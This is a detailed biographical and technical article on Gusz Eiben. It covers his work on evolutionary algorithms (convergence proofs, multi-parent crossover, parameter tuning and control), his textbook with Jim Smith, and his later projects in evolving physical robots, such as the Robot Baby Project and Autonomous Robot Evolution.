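# Gusz Eiben: a career from evolutionary computing to evolutionary robotics

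## Who is Gusz Eiben, and what posts and honours has he held?

Agoston Endre Eiben is a professor of artificial intelligence at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). He trained as a mathematician in Hungary, helped to establish evolutionary computing in Europe, and later turned to robots that reproduce, evolve and learn. Researchers in evolutionary computing design, study and apply search methods modelled on natural selection. Students of the field mostly know Eiben through *Introduction to Evolutionary Computing*, the textbook he wrote with Jim Smith. Newspaper readers are more likely to know him from the Robot Baby Project of 2016. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence*, a lecture announcement from the IT University of Copenhagen, describes the project as a showcase for the reproduction of two physical robots. According to VU Amsterdam, he ultimately wants to show that AI can arise through artificial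 evolution, and to learn how bodies and brains evolve together.

Eiben has signed papers as A. E., Ágoston E., Gusz and Guszti Eiben. Gusz and Guszti are both familiar forms of Ágoston. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the papers under all four names in one entry, *A. E. Eiben*. VU mostly calls him Guszti, while British and Danish hosts have tended to write Gusz.

### How evolutionary computing works

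An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by repeated selection and variation. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through twenty towns. The program starts with, say, a hundred random orderings of the towns and measures the length of each trip. Shorter trips get a higher fitness, the score that determines how likely the program is to select a candidate as a parent. Crossover makes a new candidate by combining parts of two or more parents, for instance by copying a run of towns from one ordering and filling in the rest in the order of another. Mutation makes a small random change to one candidate, such as swapping two towns. The new candidates then replace some or all of the old population, and the loop repeats until the trips stop getting shorter or time runs out.

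A candidate's genotype is its coded description, here a list of town numbers, and its phenotype is the solution built from that description. The two are nearly the same for a route but very different for a robot, whose genotype is data and whose phenotype is a machine.

Evolutionary robotics applies the same loop to a robot's morphology (its body plan), its controller (the program that drives it), or both. This makes the work much harder. Nobody can calculate a robot's fitness from its description, as they can the length of a route; the robot first has to act in a real or simulated environment. And if evolution changes the body, a controller that suited the parents may not suit the child.

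In an interview with Emil Rijcken, Eiben described all search as generating and testing. He said evolutionary search is special for its population, its use of crossover, and the role of chance in selection and reproduction. He added that every other search method works on a single solution at a time. That is true of the classical approach of adjusting one solution until it improves, but some other methods, such as particle swarm optimisation, also keep many candidates at once.

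### From Budapest to Amsterdam

Eiben took a master's degree in mathematics at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, where he was first introduced to artificial intelligence. The subject was esoteric at the time, and he told Rijcken that he could only daydream about what it might do. He probably graduated in 1987. That year comes from *Guszti Eiben*, a profile by the speakers' agency Speakers Academy, and it fits the rest of his career, but the profile gives the wrong title for one of his later posts.

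He then moved to the Netherlands and received a doctorate in computer science from Eindhoven University of Technology in 1991. His early subject was planning. The oldest paper that dblp lists for him, from 1989, is "Modeling Planning Problems", and in 1991 he contributed a paper to a conference in The Hague, published as Eiben (1992), *Search based planning for decision support*. He was also studying evolutionary algorithms before he finished his doctorate. In 1990, he, Emile Aarts and Kees van Hee presented a mathematical paper on genetic algorithms, one of the main families of evolutionary algorithm, at the first meeting of Parallel Problem Solving from Nature (PPSN), which became one of the field's regular conferences. They treated a genetic algorithm as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, to study whether the algorithm converges on the best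 possible solution.

Eiben's speaker biographies put the start a year earlier. One of them, carried by EvoStar, a group of European conferences on evolutionary computing, for its 2013 meeting in Vienna, dates his first paper on the subject to 1989. The only 1989 paper in dblp is the one on planning problems, so either the biography counts that paper or dblp is missing one. He was early to the field on either date. He was also still working as a mathematician in 1996, when he published on pure logic in the *Notre Dame Journal of Formal Logic*.

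Besides VU and Eindhoven, Eiben's affiliations on dblp include the Department of Computer Science at Leiden University, with no dates given. He may have been there in the 1990s, after his doctorate and before his long period at VU, but this is a guess from the order of events.

By the end of that decade he was helping to run the field's conferences as well as speaking at them. He co-edited the proceedings of three international conferences in two years: Evolutionary Programming in San Diego and the fifth PPSN in Amsterdam in 1998, and the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference in Orlando in 1999. In 2000 he chaired the training committee of EvoNet, the European network of excellence for the field, according to VU Amsterdam's *European Network of Excell. on Evolut. Com, Evonet*. That year he also belonged to the organising committee of the sixth PPSN and to DREAM, a collaboration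 on software for running evolutionary algorithms across many computers. Committees and training courses matter more than usual in a young field because it has few departments or degree programmes of its own.

Those activities from 2000 are also among the earliest in his VU profile. They suggest that he was at VU by then but do not prove it, because universities often add earlier activities to such profiles retrospectively. The 2013 EvoStar biography describes him as a professor in VU's Department of Computer Science and head of its Computational Intelligence group, so he had become a professor by 2013, and possibly much earlier.

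Sources differ on the title of Eiben's chair. Amsterdam Data Science's *Lifetime achievement prize awarded to Guszti Eiben* calls him professor of computational intelligence, as does *Robot evolution* (2023), a short article about his research. ITU called him professor of artificial intelligence in 2020, and VU does so now. The two titles overlap in time, so he probably didn't simply move from one chair to another. His group is called computational intelligence, and the larger unit he belongs to is called artificial intelligence.

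### The visiting professorship at York

Eiben has also been a visiting professor in the Department of Electronics at the University of York, in England. The earliest record of this post is Demesos' *Prof. A. E. Eiben at Lakeside Labs* (2014), an April 2014 notice for a talk in Klagenfurt, Austria. The appointment may well be older, as he already had colleagues at York. In 2013 he published a paper on the life cycle of evolving robots with a group that included Jon Timmis, a professor who was a head of department at York in 2015 (University of York, 2015).

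In June 2015, after Eiben and Smith had published a review article in *Nature*, the University of York's *Nature papers from YRL researchers* presented it as news from the university's robotics laboratory and described Eiben as a visiting professor attached to the Intelligent Systems Group. The authors' version of the article, *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, gives VU as his only address, which suggests that his main job was there. Speakers Academy calls the York post an associate professorship, which would normally mean a salaried position, but York's own description is the better one.

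The title also appears in the ITU announcement of November 2020. Rijcken calls Eiben a "special visiting professor". On 24 October 2022, he still listed York beside VU on the opening slide of a keynote in Malta, *Evoling [sic] Embodied Intelligence* (Eiben, 2022).

The last dated evidence for the York appointment is from October 2022. VU publishes a list of his ancillary activities, which it says it updates daily, and York was not on it in November 2026. The appointment has probably lapsed, though a list of that kind may leave out honorary titles. The working relationship continued after October 2022. York, the Bristol Robotics Lab, Napier University in Edinburgh and VU were partners in Autonomous Robot Evolution, a project that won a grant of two million euros in 2018, and members of that team were still publishing journal articles with Eiben in 2024.

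### Honours

VU lists three prizes for papers. The oldest is the 2001 outstanding paper award of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, a leading journal in the field. VU does not name the winning paper, but the only real candidate is "Parameter control in evolutionary algorithms" (1999), which Eiben wrote with Robert Hinterding and Zbigniew Michalewicz. It is the only article by Eiben that dblp lists in that journal before 2003. Parameter control means changing an algorithm's settings during a run, such as how often it mutates its candidates, instead of fixing them beforehand. In 2015, Eiben published a survey of later work on the topic in the same journal.

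The other two prizes are from conferences, and matching the list of recipients against dblp identifies both papers:

- On 13 April 2012 Berend Weel, Evert Haasdijk and Eiben won the best paper award at EvoApplications, the EvoStar conference for applied work. Their paper was "The Emergence of Multi-cellular Robot Organisms through On-Line On-Board Evolution". It concerns robots that join up into larger bodies, with the evolutionary algorithm running on the robots themselves while they operate.
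- On 17 September 2014 Luís Simões, Dario Izzo, Haasdijk and Eiben won the best paper award at PPSN for "Self-Adaptive Genotype-Phenotype Maps". Here a neural network does the translating from genotype to phenotype, so that the translation can adapt along with the candidates.

One of the two later prizes was for work on robots, and the other was for work on how the algorithms function internally. He was the last-named author on both.

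Eiben's largest honour is EvoStar's award for the most outstanding contribution to evolutionary computation in Europe, which he received in April 2017 with James Foster of the University of Idaho. According to Amsterdam Data Science, the organisers give the prize once a year to people with a long and outstanding career in the field. BEACON's *James Foster honored at EvoStar conference in Amsterdam* (2017) reports that SPECIES, the professional society behind the conference, honoured both men for lifetime contributions, informally at the banquet on 20 April and again at the closing session the next day. The conference, EvoStar's twentieth, was held in Amsterdam, Eiben's home city.

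EvoStar's *Evo\* Award for Outstanding Contribution to Evolutionary Computation in Europe 2020* (2020) lists pairs of winners in seven of the fifteen years from 2006 to 2020, so it was not unusual for Eiben to share the award. Marc Schoenauer (2008), Elena Marchiori (2013), Terence Fogarty (2014) and Juan Julián Merelo (2019) also won it, and all four had written papers with Eiben, which suggests how small the field is. The award is therefore good evidence of what his peers in European evolutionary computing think of him, but little evidence of how roboticists or other AI researchers see him, because they did not give it.

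### Present role

In August 2026, VU Amsterdam's *Computational Intelligence* listed Eiben as head of a group with four assistant professors, three postdoctoral researchers, four PhD students, a lab manager and a lecturer. In November 2026, the university's *prof. dr. A.E Eiben* listed him as full professor under the Network Institute, the research programme in computational intelligence, and artificial intelligence in the Faculty of Science. The only outside activity it listed was his directorship of Evolution 2000, an organisation in Amstelveen, since December 2017.

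By April 2025, dblp listed 60 journal items and 190 conference items under his name, including some prefaces and short abstracts. VU's profile also lists work in *Nature* and *Science*. The *Nature* paper is the 2015 review with Smith. *Science* here seems to refer loosely to its sister journal *Science Robotics*, where he and five co-authors published a study of flocking drones in 2018. ITU's biography lists *Science Robotics* but not *Science*.

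He was still publishing in April 2026, when he was the last-named author of a paper at EvoStar in Toulouse on unconventional hexacopters, six-rotor drones designed by combining evolution and learning. Three of his four co-authors, Jed Muff, Keiichi Ito and Karine Miras, were members of his group at VU that summer.

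## What did he contribute to evolutionary computing?

Until the late 2000s, most of Eiben's research was on evolutionary algorithms that ran purely as software. He studied whether such an algorithm will ever find the best solution, how many parents a new candidate should have, and how to choose an algorithm's settings. He and Jim Smith also wrote a textbook that treats the field as a single subject.

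### Does a genetic algorithm find the best solution?

By 1990 people had used genetic algorithms on many problems, often with good results, but there was little theory about whether the algorithms would ever find the best solution. Eiben, Aarts and Van Hee (1991) found conditions under which the search reaches an optimum with probability 1. The conditions apply to an abstract algorithm that covers both genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a search method that changes one solution at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. To find them, they described the search as a Markov chain. For a genetic algorithm, each state of the chain is a whole population.

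Conditions of this type are easiest to follow in a later version by Rudolph, in *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation*:

- The algorithm may pick any parent for mating, and crossover may leave that parent unchanged.
- Mutation can turn any candidate into any other in a finite number of steps.
- Any candidate may survive selection, however poor it is.
- The best candidate always survives, and parents compete with their children for survival.

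Each "may" or "can" means a probability that never falls below some fixed minimum. The first three conditions are enough for the algorithm to eventually find an optimum. The last, known as elitism, ensures that it keeps that optimum.

In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994), Rudolph noted that the 1990 proof assumes elitism, and examined what happens without it. He proved that the standard genetic algorithm never converges on the optimum, whichever form of crossover it uses. There is always some chance that mutation will destroy every copy of the best solution, so the population repeatedly finds it and loses it. Storing the best candidate found so far fixes this, so the guarantee depends more on keeping that candidate than on anything specific to evolution.

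The convergence proof also gives no useful information about speed. Suppose candidates are strings of 100 bits, and mutation flips each bit with a probability of 1 in 100. In the worst case, the optimum differs from the current candidate at every position, and the chance of jumping straight to it is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The proof requires only that this chance be above zero. But there are about 10³⁰ such strings, so checking them one by one would be far quicker than waiting for the jump. Real genetic algorithms usually do much better than this because selection preserves partial improvements, but the proof does not measure that benefit.

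Rudolph concluded that knowing an algorithm converges is of no practical interest, since a computer can list every solution in a finite search space in finite time. Eiben later took a milder view in *Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms*, an overview he wrote with Rudolph. They called convergence with probability 1 satisfactory from a purely theoretical standpoint, but said that speed is just as important in practice. The usual measure of speed is the number of fitness evaluations, meaning how many candidates the algorithm scores before it finds an optimum.

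### Reproduction with more than two parents

Most designers of genetic algorithms had used one or two parents to produce offspring, as in biological reproduction. In *Genetic algorithms with multi-parent recombination*, a 1994 conference paper, Eiben, Raué and Ruttkay saw no mathematical reason for this limit. They described two ways of combining any number of parents, diagonal crossover and gene scanning. Eiben had already introduced gene scanning in his 1991 doctoral thesis.

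Diagonal crossover takes n parents, cuts them all at the same n − 1 randomly chosen places, and makes n children from the pieces. Here are three parents of nine symbols each, with cuts after the third and seventh symbols:

| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAA AAAA AA | AAA BBBB CC |
| 2 | BBB BBBB BB | BBB CCCC AA |
| 3 | CCC CCCC CC | CCC AAAA BB |

Child 1 takes its first piece from parent 1, its second from parent 2 and its third from parent 3. Child 2 takes its pieces from parents 2, 3 and 1, in that order, and child 3 takes them from parents 3, 1 and 2. With two parents and one cut, this is the one-point crossover that genetic algorithms already used.

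Gene scanning makes a single child, one position at a time, from the symbols that all the parents have at that position. In the uniform version, each parent has an equal chance of supplying the symbol. In the occurrence-based version, the child gets the most common symbol. In the fitness-based version, a parent's chance is its fitness divided by the parents' total fitness. If four parents have 1, 1, 0 and 1 at some position, and the parent with the 0 is as fit as the other three put together, the child gets a 1 with probability 3/4 under the uniform rule, with certainty under the occurrence-based rule, and with probability 1/2 under the fitness-based rule. For round trips, where no town may appear twice, the program skips any town that the child already has.

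Eiben and colleagues tested scanning with two to ten parents, in about 23,000 runs. On four standard numerical functions, fitness-based scanning beat one-point crossover by 42%, 19%, 40% and 59%, and it always worked best with more than two parents. On a fifth function it was 1.3% worse. On a 30-city round-trip problem, the best multi-parent method beat the best conventional one by only 1.8%. Two parents worked best on graph colouring, which meant colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no neighbours matched.

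The largest gains from adding parents came with the occurrence-based rule, but these were partly an artefact of how the program broke ties. It always favoured the first parent, so with only two parents the child was a copy of the first, and almost any larger number would have looked good by comparison. Going from two parents to three also usually improved results much more than any later step, and Eiben and his co-authors had no sound explanation for that.

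Diagonal crossover did better still. In *Orgy in the computer*, Eiben, van Kemenade and Kok (1995) found that its success rate rose with the number of parents on all six test functions. However, with ten parents, it also makes nine cuts and produces ten children at once, and either could be the cause of the improvement.

Eiben and van Kemenade (1997), in *Diagonal crossover in genetic algorithms for numerical optimization*, tested these explanations separately by comparing normal diagonal crossover with a version that kept only one child and with a two-parent crossover that made the same number of cuts. They used eight functions and up to 30 parents, with 50 runs for each setting. The one-child version performed just like the normal one, so the number of children didn't matter. Two-parent crossover improved with more cuts, so the cuts explained part of the gain. But diagonal crossover still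 beat it on six of the eight functions, so the extra parents helped too. On the Michalewicz function, which has many false peaks, the success rate reached 80–90% with between five and twenty parents, and the search was about four times as fast as with two.

The two exceptions were the Fletcher-Powell function and Rosenbrock's function. On the Fletcher-Powell function, whose peaks are scattered at random, extra parents brought no clear advantage. Crossover relies on a piece that is good in one candidate also being good in another, and on such a landscape it often isn't. On Rosenbrock's function, a long curved valley, adding parents made diagonal crossover worse, for reasons that remained unclear. Adding parents had helped on the same function in the 1995 experiments, which used a different method of selecting parents. The best number of parents thus seems to depend on the rest of the algorithm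 as well as on the problem.

The best number of parents also varied by problem. On the Griewangk function, accuracy stopped improving at about fifteen parents, while on the Ackley function it kept improving up to 30, the most that anyone tried. Eiben and van Kemenade recommended using more than two parents as a sound rule of thumb but did not claim that diagonal crossover is always superior. The evidence supports little more than that. In 2004, *An analysis of the effectiveness of multi-parent crossover* still described the advantages of extra parents as lacking a theoretical foundation, and its own calculations for diagonal crossover showed limits as well as benefits.

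Eiben and his co-authors made the number of parents per child adjustable and measured what happened when they changed it. Hans Bremermann and colleagues had used more than two parents in the 1960s, and evolution strategies, a German branch of the field, had long drawn on many parents for a single child. But in those methods the user could usually only switch the use of multiple parents on or off.

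### Choosing an algorithm's settings

Eiben listed his affiliation as VU on the 1994 paper, Utrecht University on the 1995 paper and Leiden University on the 1997 paper. He became professor of computational intelligence at VU in August 1999, according to the editors' introduction to *The most powerful computing in the universe?* (Eiben, 2002), an overview of the field for Dutch mathematicians.

Besides the number of parents, a user has to choose many other settings, including the population size, the mutation rate, how often to apply crossover and how strongly to favour fitter candidates. These choices interact, so testing them one at a time can give misleading results. Testing them together takes many runs. Four settings with five possible values each give 625 combinations, and running each combination 100 times would take 62,500 runs.

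Eiben's 1999 survey with Robert Hinterding and Zbigniew Michalewicz, probably the paper behind his 2001 award, classified the existing approaches. It distinguished parameter control, which changes the settings during a run, from parameter tuning, which fixes them beforehand. The case for parameter control is that a search has different phases. Early on, as Eiben explained in 2002, the population is spread out and large leaps are appropriate. Later it gathers around promising solutions, and small changes work better.

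The survey divided parameter control into three kinds. The size of the mutation step, which is how far mutation typically moves a number, can illustrate all of them:

- **Deterministic control** follows a schedule fixed in advance. The step might shrink steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the run, however well the search is going.
- **Adaptive control** uses feedback from the search. Under a well-known rule from evolution strategies, the algorithm enlarges the step if more than a fifth of recent mutations were improvements, and shrinks it if fewer were.
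- **Self-adaptive control** puts the setting into the candidate's own genotype, so that the setting evolves along with the solution.

In the self-adaptive case, a candidate consists of a solution x and its own step size σ. Mutation changes both, in this order:

σ′ = σ × exp(N(0, Δσ))

x′ = x + N(0, σ′)

N(0, s) stands for a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Suppose the solution x is 4.0 and the step size σ is 0.5. If the first draw is 0.2, the new step size is 0.5 × e^0.2, or about 0.61. The algorithm then draws a number from a bell curve with that standard deviation, say −0.4, and adds it to x, so the new solution is 3.6.

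The order is essential because it ties each step size to its results. Selection depends only on the fitness of x, but a candidate with a badly chosen σ tends to have poor children, and σ dies out with them. The algorithm therefore adjusts its step sizes while solving the problem. The user still has to choose Δσ, which determines how fast the step sizes can change, so the method reduces the work of choosing settings but does not eliminate it.

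Self-adaptation came from evolution strategies, not from Eiben. The survey contributed a common vocabulary for methods that researchers had developed separately. Eiben and Rudolph said that self-adaptation had proved powerful in practice but that theorists had done little to analyse it. Eiben's follow-up survey in 2015 found methodological shortcomings in much of the later research on parameter control.

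Meanwhile he had returned to tuning, with two doctoral students at VU, Volker Nannen and Selmar Smit. In 2007 Nannen and Eiben published a tuning method called REVAC, short for relevance estimation and value calibration. It is itself a kind of evolutionary algorithm, whose candidates are sets of settings for another algorithm. It starts with settings spread evenly over the allowed ranges, runs the other algorithm with each set, and builds new sets from the better ones using uniform gene scanning, which came from Eiben's work on multiple parents. As REVAC proceeds, the surviving values of an important setting concentrate in a narrow range, while those of an unimportant one stay spread out. This shows the user which settings matter as well as which values are good.

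Nannen, Smit and Eiben applied this approach on a larger scale in 2008. They built 120 evolutionary algorithms from different combinations of methods for parent selection, survivor selection, crossover and mutation, and tuned each one to four classes of test problem. The choice of parent selection method typically affected performance the most, and mutation needed the most tuning. But the effect of any one choice depended on the others and on the computing time available for tuning.

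In 2010 Smit and Eiben used REVAC to find better settings for the algorithm that had won a 2005 competition in numerical optimisation. If even a winner's settings could be improved, those in ordinary published comparisons were probably further from their best, and some of those comparisons may have reflected the effort spent on tuning more than the quality of the algorithms. The study also found that some settings worked well across a whole set of problems by one measure of performance but not by another, so even a single algorithm may have no settings that are good in general.

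### Evolutionary art

Eiben also worked on evolving pictures. With two colleagues he made the Escher Evolver, which was shown at the Gemeentemuseum in The Hague from May to October 2000. In interactive systems like this, as Eiben described them, the user's taste replaces the fitness score. The user picks the images they like, and the program combines and mutates them to make the next set. He later worked on evolving art without a human judge. The *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Gusz Eiben*, compiled by Langdon, lists five papers with Eelco den Heijer from 2010 to 2016, including several on formulas that score how attractive an image is.

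### The textbook with Jim Smith

*Introduction to Evolutionary Computing* appeared in 2003, with a second edition in 2015. Eiben wrote it with Jim Smith, a computer scientist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, whose doctoral thesis was on self-adaptation.

When they wrote the book, the field still bore the marks of its separate origins. Eiben described four main schools in his 2002 overview, each with its own customary way of writing down a candidate:

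| School | Founders | Usual form of a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms | John Holland, US | String of bits |
| Evolution strategies | Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, Germany | List of real numbers |
| Evolutionary programming | Lawrence Fogel, US | Finite state machine, a simple automaton that follows fixed rules |
| Genetic programming | John Koza, US | Tree that represents a computer program |

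The first three schools date from the 1960s and developed separately for about fifteen years. Genetic programming followed in the early 1990s, when researchers were starting to see all of them as "dialects" of one technology. Eiben argued that the differences were mostly historical. In his view, a designer should choose the form of candidate that suits the problem, such as bits for a set of yes-or-no choices or trees for a program that plays draughts. Crossover and mutation must match that form, since a method for splicing strings will not work on trees. Selection uses only the fitness scores, so any selection method can go with any form of candidate.

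The textbook teaches the subject this way. The first edition sets out a general evolutionary algorithm and then gives each school its own chapter as a special case. The second edition goes further by covering the parts first and then gathering the schools into a single chapter on popular variants. Eiben and Smith helped unify a field that was already changing before they began, and other researchers had already produced a large shared handbook. Students who learn from their book don't have to join a school. Lecturers elsewhere have also used it, including for a university course in Brazil taught with slides adapted from the book.

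Eiben was fairly modest about what these algorithms could do. In 2002 he wrote that they seldom beat specialised methods on intensively studied problems, and that systematic comparisons with other methods were scarce. He quoted an anonymous colleague's description of an evolutionary algorithm as "the second best algorithm for any problem". He thought their strength lay in messy problems with no good mathematical model, and in design more than in strict optimisation. The second edition of the textbook ends with a chapter on one such problem, the evolution of robots.

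## How did he move from evolving software to evolving robots?

Eiben told Rijcken that his most significant contribution was perhaps his move from passive objects, such as delivery routes, to active ones with a body and a brain. Eiben's list of talks at VU shows roughly when he made the move. In 2008 he spoke about the parameters of evolutionary algorithms, and by May 2012 his subject was "Embodied Artificial Evolution".

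### The argument in three papers

A position paper from the same spring covered the same subject as that talk. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) argued that evolution could soon take place outside the computer. In most evolutionary computing, both the process and its result are digital. Sometimes a program evolves a design, such as one for an antenna, and people then build the winner. Eiben and his co-authors wanted the process itself to be physical, with real objects that reproduce and compete, and they called this the Evolution of Things.

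Such a system would have physical individuals, real births and deaths, and selection by the environment, with or without a task set by the user. Ideally, the individuals would also decide when and with whom to mate. Most of what roboticists then called embodied evolution fell short, because it evolved programs on robots whose bodies never changed.

The paper also covered bacteria and artificial cells. Bacteria reproduce without any help from engineers, which is a large advantage over robots. But an experimenter can easily replace one mutation method with another in a robot, while changing a single molecular interaction in a cell may be nearly impossible.

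*From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, a chapter that Eiben wrote with Geoff Nitschke, describes the 2012 paper as the earliest they know of to deal specifically with the artificial evolution of physical entities. That claim has to be read narrowly, because Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had evolved robots in simulation and built them in 2000, and Richard Watson and colleagues had evolved controllers on real robots by 2002. Still, few people had followed Lipson and Pollack. According to Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), only a handful of real robots had evolved bodies.

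In 2013 Eiben and six co-authors, including Jon Timmis, Andy Tyrrell and Alan Winfield, described a life cycle for such robots called the Triangle of Life. Its corners are a genotype, the newborn robot built from it, and the adult robot. The newborn inherits its brain and becomes an adult by learning. The adult may then reproduce, which creates a new genotype and starts the cycle again. In Robohub's *The triangle of life*, one of the co-authors stressed that no one had demonstrated the cycle. The paper's examples showed only fragments of it and came from Symbrion, a European project on robots that join into larger bodies.

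The 2015 *Nature* article with Jim Smith introduced the idea to a general scientific readership. Its abstract describes a field entering a new phase as evolutionary algorithms move into hardware. Eiben usually presents this as a historical sequence: Darwin described evolution in living things in the 19th century, computer scientists put it into software in the 20th, and engineers are putting it into hardware in the 21st. In 2015, the move into hardware was mostly a plan.

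### Why hardware is harder

The most obvious problem with evolving physical robots is the time each trial takes. Eiben and his colleagues could test multi-parent crossover in thousands of runs because each one took only computer time. If printing, assembling and testing one robot takes a day, a single run of a modest experiment, with 20 robots per generation and 50 generations, would take 1,000 days, or almost three years. *Evolutionary robotics*, a 2015 review that Eiben co-wrote, notes that tests also wear the machines out. Simulation is faster and causes no wear, but it leads to the reality gap: a robot that walks well in an imperfect simulation may fall over on a real floor.

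Experimenters also have less control over evolution in physical robots. A program can keep its population at exactly 100 and restore an earlier copy if something goes wrong, but a population of real robots could die out or grow out of control, with no earlier copy to restore. Eiben and colleagues wrote that experimenters are not "omnipotent system administrators" in real life.

A newborn robot's brain may also not suit its body. If one parent has four legs and the other has two legs and two wheels, their child may have three legs and a wheel, a body that neither parent's controller has ever driven. The child may perform badly even though its body is good, and selection would then discard the body because of the brain. Eiben's solution, in the Triangle of Life and since, is for every newborn to learn to use its body before it is evaluated.

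Eiben's *Real-World Robot Evolution* critically examined whether robots could be evolved in the real world. He considered sample efficiency (getting good results from few robots) a key prerequisite. He saw promise in learning, filtering out poor genotypes before building robots from them, and combining real evolution with simulation.

### The EvoSphere

The EvoSphere, which Eiben presented in 2015, turns the Triangle of Life into a facility with three parts:

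1. The **Robot Fabricator**, or birth clinic, builds a robot from a genotype.
2. In the **Training Center**, or nursery, the newborn learns to control its body. It cannot have children yet.
3. In the **arena**, trained robots work and reproduce. Their performance determines which of them become parents, and the new genotypes go back to the fabricator.

Robots can be born only in the fabricator, which Eiben also values as a safety measure.

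Eiben calls the facility a robot breeding farm when people supervise the selection and training. His favourite example is a robot for monitoring a rainforest. Nobody knows in advance whether it should have legs or wheels, or be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or big enough to trample it. A farm could breed robots in a mock forest for many generations, and engineers would then send copies of the best into the real forest.

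Eiben calls this second-order engineering, because people design the process that produces the robot instead of designing the robot. They still decide how a genotype describes a robot, how mutation and crossover work, and what counts as fitness.

### The Robot Baby Project

In May 2016 Eiben's team bred a third robot from two parents. The parents, nicknamed Spider and Gecko, had bodies made of 3D-printed blocks and motorised joints. Hart (2022), in *Towards the Autonomous Evolution of Robot Ecosystems*, attributes to the team's 2016 work a mating rule under which two robots reproduce when they come within a set distance of each other. The program then combines their genotypes. The child inherited a mixture of its parents' body plans, and the team printed its parts and assembled them by hand.

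The project showed that the genotypes of two physical robots can produce a third, but it did not show robots evolving. Eiben's 2022 slides divide evolution into selection, which he marked as "easy", and reproduction, and the project tackled only reproduction. With only one child, there were no offspring to select between and no way to tell whether later generations would improve. The team accordingly subtitled its 2017 article "A Proof of Concept".

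Rijcken calls Eiben the first in the world to let two robots have a baby, and VU Amsterdam also refers to the "first robot baby". In 2005, Victor Zykov, Lipson and colleagues had already described in *Nature* modular robots that built copies of themselves from a supply of ready-made modules. But a copy has only one parent and no new mix of traits, so selection has no variation to act on.

*Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a more serious rival. The researchers used a "mother robot" to build candidates from modules, track their movement with a camera and score them, while a computer evolved the designs. They evolved physical bodies a year before the Robot Baby Project, which did not achieve this. The claim to be first therefore holds only in the narrow sense that Eiben's team was apparently the first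 to have two robots meet, mate and produce a child that inherited from both.

### Autonomous Robot Evolution

The two-million-euro Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) project, funded by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, set out to automate the cycle. According to Communications of the ACM, its practical aim was to let evolution design robots for dismantling nuclear power plants, because engineers cannot know beforehand what kind of robot such a plant needs.

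According to York's record for *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (2019), a paper on the project's robot-building machine, the project ran from 3 August 2018 to 16 December 2022, with Tyrrell as principal investigator and Timmis as co-investigator. By 2022 Timmis represented the University of Sunderland. Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, represented the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Emma Hart represented Edinburgh Napier University. Tyrrell, Timmis and Winfield had worked on the Triangle of Life. Hart was a newer collaborator whose group studied how to combine the evolution of bodies with the learning of controllers. She credited most of the work to seven researchers junior to the professors, including Léni Le Goff, Edgar Buchanan and Matt Hale.

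The team built a RoboFab, their version of the birth clinic. It 3D-prints a skeleton, and a robotic arm then takes a small computer, sensors, and wheels or joints from a bank of components, attaches them to the skeleton, and wires them up. The skeleton can therefore evolve into almost any shape, whereas the robot baby's body was an arrangement of standard blocks.

Each genotype contains two networks. One generates the body, and a check rejects any shape that the RoboFab could not print or assemble. The other generates the connection strengths of a neural controller with the right number of inputs and outputs for that body. The system keeps an archive of good controllers, sorted by features such as the number of wheels, joints and sensors. If the archive has a controller from a similar robot, a new robot starts with it. Hart reported that this makes learning considerably faster.

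Because building robots is slow, the team ran a simulated population alongside the physical one. The simulation explores many designs quickly, and the physical robots show which designs work only in simulation. A virtual mother can have a child with a physical father because both have the same kind of genotype.

ARE did not produce robots that could clean up a reactor. Before the project ended, Eiben told Rijcken, "we will not make it". He called that typical of visionary projects and said that with four more years of funding, the partners would know how to succeed. In 2022, Hart still described the full EvoSphere as "envisioned". According to *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve as of that year. ARE had automated much of the building, but there was still no evolving population of physical robots.

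### Does the body matter more than the brain?

In a 2018 conference paper, Eiben, Milan Jelisavcic and Diederik Roijers studied whether a robot's body or its brain contributes more to its performance. Eiben told Rijcken that they made 25 bodies and 25 brains, designed so that any brain could drive any body, and tested all 625 combinations in simulation. They then measured how widely fitness varied when they kept the body and changed the brain, and when they did the reverse.

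Here is an invented example with three of each, where the numbers are speeds in centimetres per second:

| | Brain 1 | Brain 2 | Brain 3 | Range for this body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Body B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Body C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Range for this brain** | 9 | 9 | 9 | |

The speeds of robots with body A vary by only 2 cm/s across different brains, while the speeds of robots with brain 1 vary by 9 cm/s across different bodies. The body therefore matters more here. Eiben's team measured the spread by standard deviation instead of range, and found that it was always smaller when the body was fixed than when the brain was fixed.

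For the same paper, his 2022 slides show a table of 100 bodies and 100 brains, which would make 10,000 robots, so the size of the experiment is uncertain. The conclusion is the same in both accounts.

A bigger problem is that the result depends on which bodies and brains go into the table. If the bodies had been nearly identical and the brains very different, the brains would have come out as more important. Requiring every brain to work in every body may also favour general-purpose brains that don't exploit any body particularly well. Eiben acknowledged that the answer can depend on the set-up, the robot design and the environment, and limited his conclusion to his own system. VU Amsterdam's *Analysing the Relative Importance of Robot Brains and Bodies* likewise presents a general method with a case study on modular robots, and that method is more useful than the headline result.

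### Learning after birth

Learning in the nursery differs from ordinary machine learning because every newborn robot has a new body, and the method has to work on it in few trials. According to Eiben's slides, 100 to 150 trials can be enough, which takes about two hours per robot at a minute per trial. With Fuda van Diggelen and Eliseo Ferrante, he compared several learning methods on evolvable robots. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to predict which settings to try next, was significantly faster and more consistent than the others.

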